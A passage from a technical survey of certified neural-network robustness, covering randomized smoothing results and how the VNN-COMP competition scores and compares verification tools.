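The radius is limited even when all n copies agree, because the best bound is then α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Even a base classifier that returned the same class for every input would get no larger certificate, although no attack could change its vote. The limit grows slowly with more sampling, from 3.2σ for 10,000 copies to 4.35σ for a million.

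The certificate is a statement about g, not about f. With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, either the procedure abstains or g really does return the stated class everywhere within the stated radius. The base network may still misclassify points inside that ball, including x itself. The error probability applies to each input separately, so 10,000 certificates could include up to ten false ones on average. (The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.)

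A system in use can also only estimate g. For ordinary predictions, Cohen and colleagues take a vote over perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and abstain if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and force abstentions, even though g's true answer does not change.

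### Choosing the noise level

The theorem holds for every base classifier, but it is useful only if the classifier still recognises images under heavy noise. In high dimensions the noise is much longer than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has length 0.5·√3,072 ≈ 27.7, about 24 times the radius of 1.163. Researchers therefore train the base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training.

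More noise raises the largest radius that the method can certify but destroys more of the image. These are the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, in percent:

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19 | 44 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |

The original table lists σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0. This must be an error, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.9. The row above therefore uses the next noise level up and its standard accuracy. A change of length 1 could, for example, alter 100 pixel values by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 values by 8.

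### Two ensemble papers at ICLR 2022

Certified radii depend on how often the base classifier predicts the same class under noise. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) made these predictions more consistent by averaging the scores of several networks with the same architecture and training method but different random seeds.

Suppose that, under noise, the margin between the top class and its only serious rival is roughly Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then p = Φ(μ/s), and the certified radius is σμ/s. Averaging k similar networks leaves μ about the same but multiplies the variance by

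(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between the networks' responses to the noise. If ζ were 0.5, ten networks would reduce the variance to 55% and increase the radius by 35%. Drawing more samples from one network cannot do this, because it only estimates the same p more precisely. In one example with small networks, an ensemble of 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while 50 times as many samples from a single network raised it by 28%.

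The CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5 are below. Accuracies are percentages of 500 test images, and misclassified images have a radius of 0 in the average. "Consistency" training penalises disagreement between predictions on noisy copies of an image, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Networks | Standard | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Average radius |
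|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 0.535 |
| Noise only | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 | 0.708 |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 0.756 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 0.707 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 0.730 |

Ensembling raised the average certified radius by 21% with plain noise training, but by only 7% with Consistency and 3% with SmoothAdv, which already make a single network's predictions consistent under noise. Ensembles of three to five networks gave most of the benefit.

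Ten networks would normally take ten times as long to certify as one, so Horváth and colleagues found two ways to save computation without weakening the statistical guarantee. With adaptive sampling, the user fixes a target radius and the program draws copies in up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. It stops after any stage where the lower bound on p is high enough, or where an upper bound shows that more sampling would almost certainly be futile. Because there are four chances to make a false claim, each stage may use only a quarter of α. A target radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25 requires p ≥ 0.841, and 100 copies that all receive the same label give a lower bound of 0.92. A target of 1.5 with σ = 0.5 requires p ≥ 0.9987, which takes more than 6,000 copies with the same label.

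The other technique is to query the networks in order of accuracy and stop when the first five agree. Together, the two techniques made certification 67 times faster at the easier target and 12 times faster at the harder one. In both cases, certifying the ensemble was faster than certifying a single network with the standard procedure.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, trained the members of an ensemble to differ from each other. Their analysis concerns the gradient of each network's margin, which shows the direction in which the margin changes fastest. An equally weighted ensemble is robust at radius r if, for every rival class,

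length of the average gradient ≤ (average margin)/r − βr,

where β limits how quickly the gradients can change. If two networks have gradients of length 1, the average has length 1 when they point the same way, 0.71 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. An attacker who lowers one network's margin then does less damage to the other's.

The same inequality with + βr on the right is necessary for robustness. If this condition holds but the first does not, the theorem does not establish whether the model is robust. Gaussian smoothing of the scores guarantees β = 2/σ². Since the average margin is at most 1, the first condition can hold only for radii up to about 0.71σ, far below the radii of interest. The theorem is therefore used to guide training, and the certificates come from sampling.

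Diversity-regularised training (DRT) adds two penalties for each pair of networks that both classify a noisy training image correctly. One is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the other grows as their margins shrink. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, use the best noise level for each radius:

| Training | Networks | Standard | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 |
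|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise only | 3 | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Noise only + DRT | 3 | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SmoothAdv | 3 | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| SmoothAdv + DRT | 3 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

Yang and colleagues report gains from ordinary ensembles similar to those Horváth and colleagues report, though they seem to contradict that paper by calling the gains marginal. In both papers, an ordinary ensemble adds six to eight points of certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 after plain noise training, and much less after SmoothAdv. DRT helps most at large radii, where it more than doubles the gain of an ordinary SmoothAdv ensemble. On ImageNet with SmoothAdv, DRT raised certified accuracy at radius 3 from 22.0% to 23.2% but lowered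 standard accuracy from 55.2% to 49.8%.

### Removing the noise before classifying

A different approach is to clean each noisy copy and pass it to an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier together count as f and the certificate remains valid. Early denoisers were too weak for this to work well. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths.

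Diffusion models train on images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·η, where η is random noise, while smoothing produces x + ση. Multiplying the smoothed image by √a makes the two match if (1 − a)/a = σ², so a = 1/(1 + σ²). For example, σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's brightness scale gives a = 0.8. The program finds the diffusion step with this value of a, denoises the scaled image once and classifies the result.

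Image generators normally repeat the denoising step many times, adding a little fresh noise each time. This produces sharper images but often invents details, which may cause the classifier to identify a different object. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image and is much faster. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improved accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 72.3% of the images denoised by a standard diffusion model, but only 60.1% of those denoised by a model trained on that noise level alone.

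Certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, one network | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary ensembles | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| DRT ensembles | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Diffusion denoising gained 14 points at radius 0.5 without training any network. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had 305 million parameters and had been trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, however, a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 images, with some fine-tuning on denoised ones, reached 63.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for a larger classifier with extra data and no fine-tuning. The DRT ensembles remained ahead at large radii, probably because the denoiser also adds content that was not in the original image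 when the noise is very strong. Certification is also slow. At the reported 825 copies per second, processing 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed the denoiser's errors. For each training image, they adjusted the noise so that the denoised result misled the classifier as much as possible, then trained the classifier on that result. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points, and the lead over the earlier 71.1% at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. At radius 3.0, the original diffusion method reached 13.1%, and the improvement over it is too large to be explained by chance.

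Using one σ for all images is a compromise, since some images tolerate much more noise than others. Letting σ depend on the input breaks the original proof, because an attacker's change to the image could also change the noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To keep it constant, they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities are added together. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier input-dependent methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computing time.

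Lin and colleagues avoid most of the sampling. They run the network once, approximate its response to noise by a linear function, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. But their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution. The network's actual predictions under noise may be distributed differently, particularly since the noise is large and a linear approximation is meant for small changes. These figures therefore should not be ranked alongside those from direct sampling.

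*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) derives its certificates from the internal representations of a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 78.2% at radius 0.5, compared with 62.8% for Hedayatnia and colleagues, and 40.5% at radius 1.0, compared with their 46.6%. On ImageNet, its method is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based smoothing but certifies fewer images.

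### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ perturbations

An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all d coordinates by ε makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 1.163, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is about 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, but only 0.8/255 on an ImageNet input with d = 150,528. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, even if the classifier assigned every noisy copy to the same class.

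On CIFAR-10, converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ gives usable but weak results. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. The best DRT ensemble certifies 24.1% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, well below the 40.06% that the ℓ∞ distance network certifies directly.

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, but Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no noise distribution can avoid a dependence on the dimension d for ℓ∞. When the gap between the top two classes is held fixed, any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a typical size proportional to ε√d in 99% of the pixels. According to *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

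These theorems describe how the noise must grow but do not set a numerical limit for images of a particular size. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information, but larger images can also tolerate more noise. If one enlarges a 56-by-56 image to 224 by 224, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same, so higher resolution need not make the problem worse.

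The results also assume that the certificate uses only class probabilities under noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) attributes smoothing's main advantage, that it works with any classifier, to this restriction. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that, with only these probabilities, no smoothing method can certify a useful ℓ∞ radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. A method that collected more information about the base classifier could avoid this limit, a possibility that *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explores in theory.

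## How verifiers are compared on benchmark networks

The certified accuracy of a network can depend heavily on which verifier is used. On ResNet8-A, one verifier certified 11 of 100 images and another certified 23. The papers that introduce verifiers make it hard to tell which one is best. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that researchers often test on a few networks chosen for that study, so several methods can count as state of the art without having been compared directly. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020, runs all tools on the same problems under the same rules.

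### Instances, benchmarks and file formats

An instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example 100 images for one classifier, each with a limit of 200 seconds. The time limits in a benchmark should total no more than six hours.

Networks come as ONNX files, a common exchange format that lists a network's layers and weights. Properties come in a format called VNN-LIB, which describes the counterexample and not the property itself. For the toy network with inputs between −1 and 1 and margin f, the file would contain these constraints:

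−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,  f ≤ 0.

A verifier returns "unsat" if no input satisfies all the constraints, which means the property holds. It returns "sat" if some input does, and must also supply that input. For an image classifier with ten classes, the last constraint is a list of nine alternatives joined by "or", one for each class that might outscore the correct one.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. It also could not express some simple properties. The LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, requires the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of the input. VNN-LIB could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the proposers added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output layer. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in May 2026, has a formal grammar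 and allows nonlinear constraints, several networks in one property, and several runs of the same network. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition was available in the new format.

### The networks

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that networks and properties grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022, and the range is now very wide. The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks and the number of instances that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided in each.

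| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Images in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
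| TLL | Artificial test functions | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 32 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet photographs | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

(For the CIFAR-100 networks, the 2022 report gives parameter counts four times as large. It may list file sizes in megabytes, since a 32-bit weight takes up four bytes.)

A network's number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but in some of its instances the attacker can change only one pixel, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances. The ViT benchmark has two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They have two or three layers and about one two-thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances undecided. The traffic-sign networks round their weights to 1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them; the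 tools found counterexamples in all 36 instances they decided.

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark, which has 45 networks and ten properties. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2017, Reluplex needed 110 hours for the slowest property. In 2026, on faster hardware, three tools decided all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds.

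### How the scoring works

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". The organisers then convert its points on each benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points, and add up these percentages to get the final score.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 160 instances and received 1,600 points, the most of any tool, so its benchmark score was 100. NeuralSAT decided 137 and received 1,370 points, so its score was 1,370/1,600, or 85.6. A tool with negative points gets a benchmark score of 0, the same as a tool that did not take part. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so its score was 0.

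Normalisation gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of size. The smallest benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition covers safety certificates for control systems and has 12 instances. Each is worth 8.3 points of the final score, compared with 0.09 points for an instance of safeNLP.

It also makes each score depend on the other entrants. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT answered "holds" for all 200 instances. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points, and α,β-CROWN, which had proved 123 instances, scored 61.5 instead of 100.

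With 10 points for a correct answer and a 150-point penalty for a wrong one, a tool that answers "holds" without a proof and is right with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above 93.75%. In 2022, when the penalty was 100 points, the threshold was 90.9%. The share of true properties can exceed either threshold in benchmarks from which the proposers have removed most false properties.

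The 2022 rules also gave 2 extra points to the fastest tool on each solved instance and 1 to the second fastest. These bonuses could outweigh the points for solving one more instance. On a benchmark that the MN-BaB team had proposed, α,β-CROWN solved 39 instances and MN-BaB 38, but both received 435 points because MN-BaB was more often the fastest. The organisers dropped the bonuses in 2025.

### The standings in 2022 and 2026

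Eleven teams took part in the 2022 competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists the top scores as 1,274.9 for α,β-CROWN, 1,017.5 for MN-BaB and 892.4 for VeriNet, a verifier from Imperial College London. All three combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound and ran on GPUs. nnenum, which ran on CPUs, came fourth with 534.0. The highest possible total was 1,300, from thirteen scores of up to 100 each. The report counts only twelve scored benchmarks because two of those scores came from separate halves of one benchmark.

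The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in its regular track, which consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. Six more benchmarks with 245 instances formed an extended track. The text of the report speaks of eleven teams, while its table lists thirteen tools. The two numbers are consistent if each group counts once, since Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University entered two tools each. The first nine places in the regular track were:

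| Tool | Score | Decided | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
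| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The same three tools led the extended track, with 600, 574 and 478 points out of a possible 600.

Vibecheck was the surprise. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes in the style of α-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that Wehbe and Bak think may be new. It had the best or joint best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. Bak had been developing verifiers for years, but his older tool, nnenum, came eleventh with 489.3 points.

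The 65.4-point gap between α,β-CROWN in first place and Vibecheck in second comes from few instances. The two tools had equal scores on 13 benchmarks. On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, and those 14 instances account for 38.9 points of the gap. A different sample of benchmarks could easily have reversed the order. Both tools' lead over PyRAT, which decided over 400 fewer instances, depends much less on the choice of benchmarks.

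Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a minimal baseline that uses an attack and linear bounds and never splits a problem into cases. It decided 46% of all instances, although more than half of these came from safeNLP. It decided 149 of 150 instances on a malware-classification benchmark, so that benchmark is no longer useful for comparing advanced verifiers. It did not prove any instances on the two ResNet benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

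Scores from different years can't be compared, because each is relative to the best tools of its year. α,β-CROWN scored about 98% of the maximum in both 2022 and 2026, but this doesn't show how much it improved. Both reports suggest that future competitions could track progress with a fixed set of scored benchmarks.

### Filtered instances

SuperSimple's failure on the ResNets has a partly artificial cause. When the α,β-CROWN team proposed these benchmarks, it discarded every image that CROWN alone could certify. In 2022 it also discarded images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. For one of the CIFAR-100 networks, the original measurements divide the test set like this:

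- 45.4% of the images are misclassified.
- 14.2% are classified correctly, but PGD finds an adversarial example.
- 29.1% are certified by CROWN.
- 11.3% are left, and the benchmark samples only from these.

Without the filter, most instances would be easy for every serious tool, and the competition would waste computing time on them. But filtering with one particular method can change the ranking. Suppose CROWN certifies 50 of 100 images. Tool A certifies those 50 and 10 others, while tool B certifies 35 of them and 20 others. Tool A leads 60 to 55 on the full set, but tool B leads 20 to 10 after the filter removes the 50 images that CROWN certifies.

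Other proposers adjust the perturbation radius. In the oval21 benchmark, each image has its own radius, at which neither a standard relaxation nor an attack can settle whether the network is robust. The proposers search for the radius at which the relaxation stops proving robustness and the larger radius at which the attack starts to succeed, then go two thirds of the way from the first to the second. For example, if the relaxation fails from 1/255 and the attack succeeds from 4/255, the instance uses 3/255.

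The benchmark of networks trained with MTL-IBP selects instances by the running time of α,β-CROWN. For each of six networks, it contains two instances that the tool had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of all the test images. Selecting by running time is a sensible way to find hard problems, but it measures difficulty only for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck decided 33 of the 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN decided 38.

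The 2024 revision of the ResNet benchmarks kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch tools that wrongly return "holds".

### Benchmarks proposed by competitors

Most benchmarks come from people who also enter tools in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. A team may propose problems that suit its methods, or may have spent years improving its methods on them.

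The published scores allow a rough check of how α,β-CROWN's own seven benchmarks affected its lead. On those seven, α,β-CROWN scored 643.9 and Vibecheck 646.1, so leaving them out would increase its lead over Vibecheck slightly, from 65.4 to 67.6 points. Its lead over third-placed PyRAT would shrink by half, because that lead averaged 38 points per benchmark on the seven and 16 on the other seventeen. The order of the first four tools would stay the same.

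FastBATLLNN, an extreme case from 2022, can verify only two-level lattice networks, a special architecture for which it has a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of inputs is fixed. Its developer proposed the benchmark of these networks. The tool decided all 32 instances, as did MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN, and was fastest or tied for fastest on each. It finished ninth of eleven overall, with 100 points, because it could not run on the other benchmarks.

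The organisers are not independent of the competitors. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belong to teams that entered a tool. But the organisers publish the benchmarks, scoring scripts and result files, so others can check the outcome.

### Tuning, unsupported layers and hardware

Developers know the benchmark networks in advance and configure their tools for each one. In 2022, for instance, the MN-BaB team chose by hand whether to split neurons, split inputs or use a full mixed-integer encoding. According to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to fix their settings before the final test instances became public, which limits how closely they can tune a tool to individual instances. NeuralSAT is an exception, since its developers use the same settings for every benchmark. A score therefore measures how well a tool performs when its developers configure it, and a new user may get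 much worse results.

A tool that cannot read a network scores no points on that benchmark, the same as if it had run out of time. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and averaged 91 points on the 11 of 24 benchmarks it entered. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, averaged about 60 points on 19 benchmarks and finished two places higher. Bright equalled or beat NNV on all 11 benchmarks they had in common, so the overall ranking puts the two in the wrong order for someone with an ordinary ReLU network.

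All tools run on rented computers of similar price, about three dollars an hour in 2022. In 2026, teams could choose 64 processor cores without a GPU, or a GPU with 8 or 32 cores. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a GPU. König argues that the comparison is not entirely fair even at equal prices, because a GPU-based verifier uses the whole machine for one instance, while a CPU-based one could work on a different instance on each core. The competition rewards solving a single instance quickly, but someone certifying 10,000 images cares about the total cost.

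The scoring formula itself seems to have little effect on the rankings. Kaulen and colleagues recalculated the 2025 ranking with an alternative formula, and only NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, changed positions. For 2026, counting decided instances instead of normalised points would leave the top four unchanged and move Bright from seventh to fifth.

### Tools that solve different instances

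König and his co-workers tested whether the second-best verifier solves only instances that the winner also solves or some that the winner misses, which a ranking does not show. They ran eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They used 100 images per network, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012 (about 3/255), and a time limit of one hour per instance. Unlike the competition teams, they left every tool on its default settings, as a practitioner might. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

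Verifiers can be compared by how much each adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only that tool solves. This number can mislead when tools are alike. If a group has only two tools, and both solve the same 90 instances and no others, each has a marginal contribution of 0, though a user needs one of them. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group. Each of the two tools adds 90 instances when it joins first and none when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 45.

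For the ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances per dataset, the three GPU-based verifiers gave these results:

| Verifier | MNIST solved | Marginal | Shapley | CIFAR-10 solved | Marginal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

BaDNB is part of the OVAL framework, which came third in the 2021 competition and did not enter in 2022. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but it solved none that both other verifiers missed. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved about 500 more instances than α,β-CROWN, including 250 that neither of the other verifiers could solve.

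The five CPU-based verifiers differed even more, and no CIFAR-10 instance was solvable by all five. Neurify, the best of them, solved 915 instances with an hour for each. Running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each per instance solved 963 with the same total computing time. König reports a similar pattern in the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other did not.

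Some of these differences have causes other than proving power. Each CPU-based tool stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances, usually because it did not support the network. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because their files describe an image as a three-dimensional array, and Neurify accepts only two or four dimensions. Unsupported networks also account for much of BaDNB's poor result on MNIST. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, 2,262 had a counterexample, so the right half of the table mostly compares how well the tools search for adversarial examples. The results are still a good reason to try a second tool when the first one fails, whatever the cause.

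König also compared the two kinds of hardware at equal cost. The GPU machine in his calculation cost 46.9 times as much per hour as the CPU machine, so he cut the time limit for GPU-based tools from an hour to about 77 seconds. The GPU-based tools were still the cheapest choice in many categories. But across all radii tested on MNIST ReLU networks, the CPU-based verifier Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of any tool.

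### Making a network harder without changing its function

Old benchmarks become too easy, and new networks take work to train. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, instead makes existing instances harder by turning stable neurons unstable.

The network from the section on exact verification shows how this works. Its second neuron always has an input z₂ between 0.4 and 0.8, so y₂ = z₂ and no relaxation is needed. Class c leads by y₂ − 3y₁ − 0.2, where only the first neuron is unstable, and backward substitution proves that the lead is at least 0.05. The true minimum is 0.1. Now write the second neuron's output as

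y₂ = 0.6 + max(0, z₂ − 0.6) − max(0, 0.6 − z₂).

This is the same number for every input, but both new ReLUs can be active or inactive within the ball, so the network has three unstable neurons instead of one. With the triangle relaxation, the terms can differ from the true y₂ by up to 0.1, and the best lower bound on the lead falls from 0.05 to 0. Because this bound is no longer positive, the verifier has to split neurons to prove a property it could previously prove in one pass.

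The 2026 benchmark contains 120 instances based on ACAS Xu, oval21 and two other older benchmarks. Some use the original network, while others use a rewritten one and allow three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances, NeuralSAT and ACT each decided 108, PyRAT decided 94 and SuperSimple decided 52. The benchmark also shows that a tool's score on other benchmarks depends on how the proposer wrote the network. A tool that simplified networks before verifying them could gain a lot on instances like these without a better proof method.

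### Competition scores and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy measures a network's robustness over a whole test set, including the images it misclassifies, at one fixed radius. Competition scores instead compare verifiers with each other on problems chosen for their difficulty.

A verifier's benchmark score can differ widely from the share of test images it certifies. For the CIFAR-100 network above, CROWN certifies 29.1% of the test images, and 11.3% are left for the benchmark. If one verifier proves 80% of these filtered instances, the most of any tool, and another proves 50%, their benchmark scores are 100 and 62.5. If both can also prove everything that CROWN can, they certify 38.2% and 34.8% of the test set, a difference of 3.4 points. A tool that runs only CROWN would score 0 and still certify 29.1%.

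Proposers select both the networks and the images for difficulty. According to Müller and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team trained its ResNets with a mix of certified and adversarial losses, placing 95% to 99% of the weight on the certified loss. The team mixed them because IBP alone could easily verify networks trained with only the certified loss, while no tool could verify networks trained with only the adversarial loss. Nearly every verifier would report the same certified accuracy for a network trained only to have tight interval bounds.

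The competition also gives a counterexample as much credit as a proof, whereas in certified accuracy a counterexample only confirms that an image does not count. On safeNLP, 662 of the 1,080 correct answers are counterexamples. A tool with an excellent attack and weak bounds can therefore place well in the competition but certify very little. In 2026, n2v found 1,045 counterexamples and NeuralSAT found 998, but n2v proved only 632 properties, while NeuralSAT proved 1,639.

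## How a verifier can be wrong

The proofs that the methods in the earlier sections are sound, and so never declare a false property to hold, mostly assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. But a certificate for a network in actual use depends on three separate claims:

- The algorithm is sound, so in exact arithmetic its bounds contain every value the network can produce.
- The program that implements the algorithm computes valid bounds, despite rounding errors and possible bugs.
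- The deployed network stays within those bounds, although it also rounds, often on different hardware and in a different order.

A mathematical proof of the method usually covers only the first claim.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store real numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the 64-bit format, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of a sum can change its result:

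(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0,  but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

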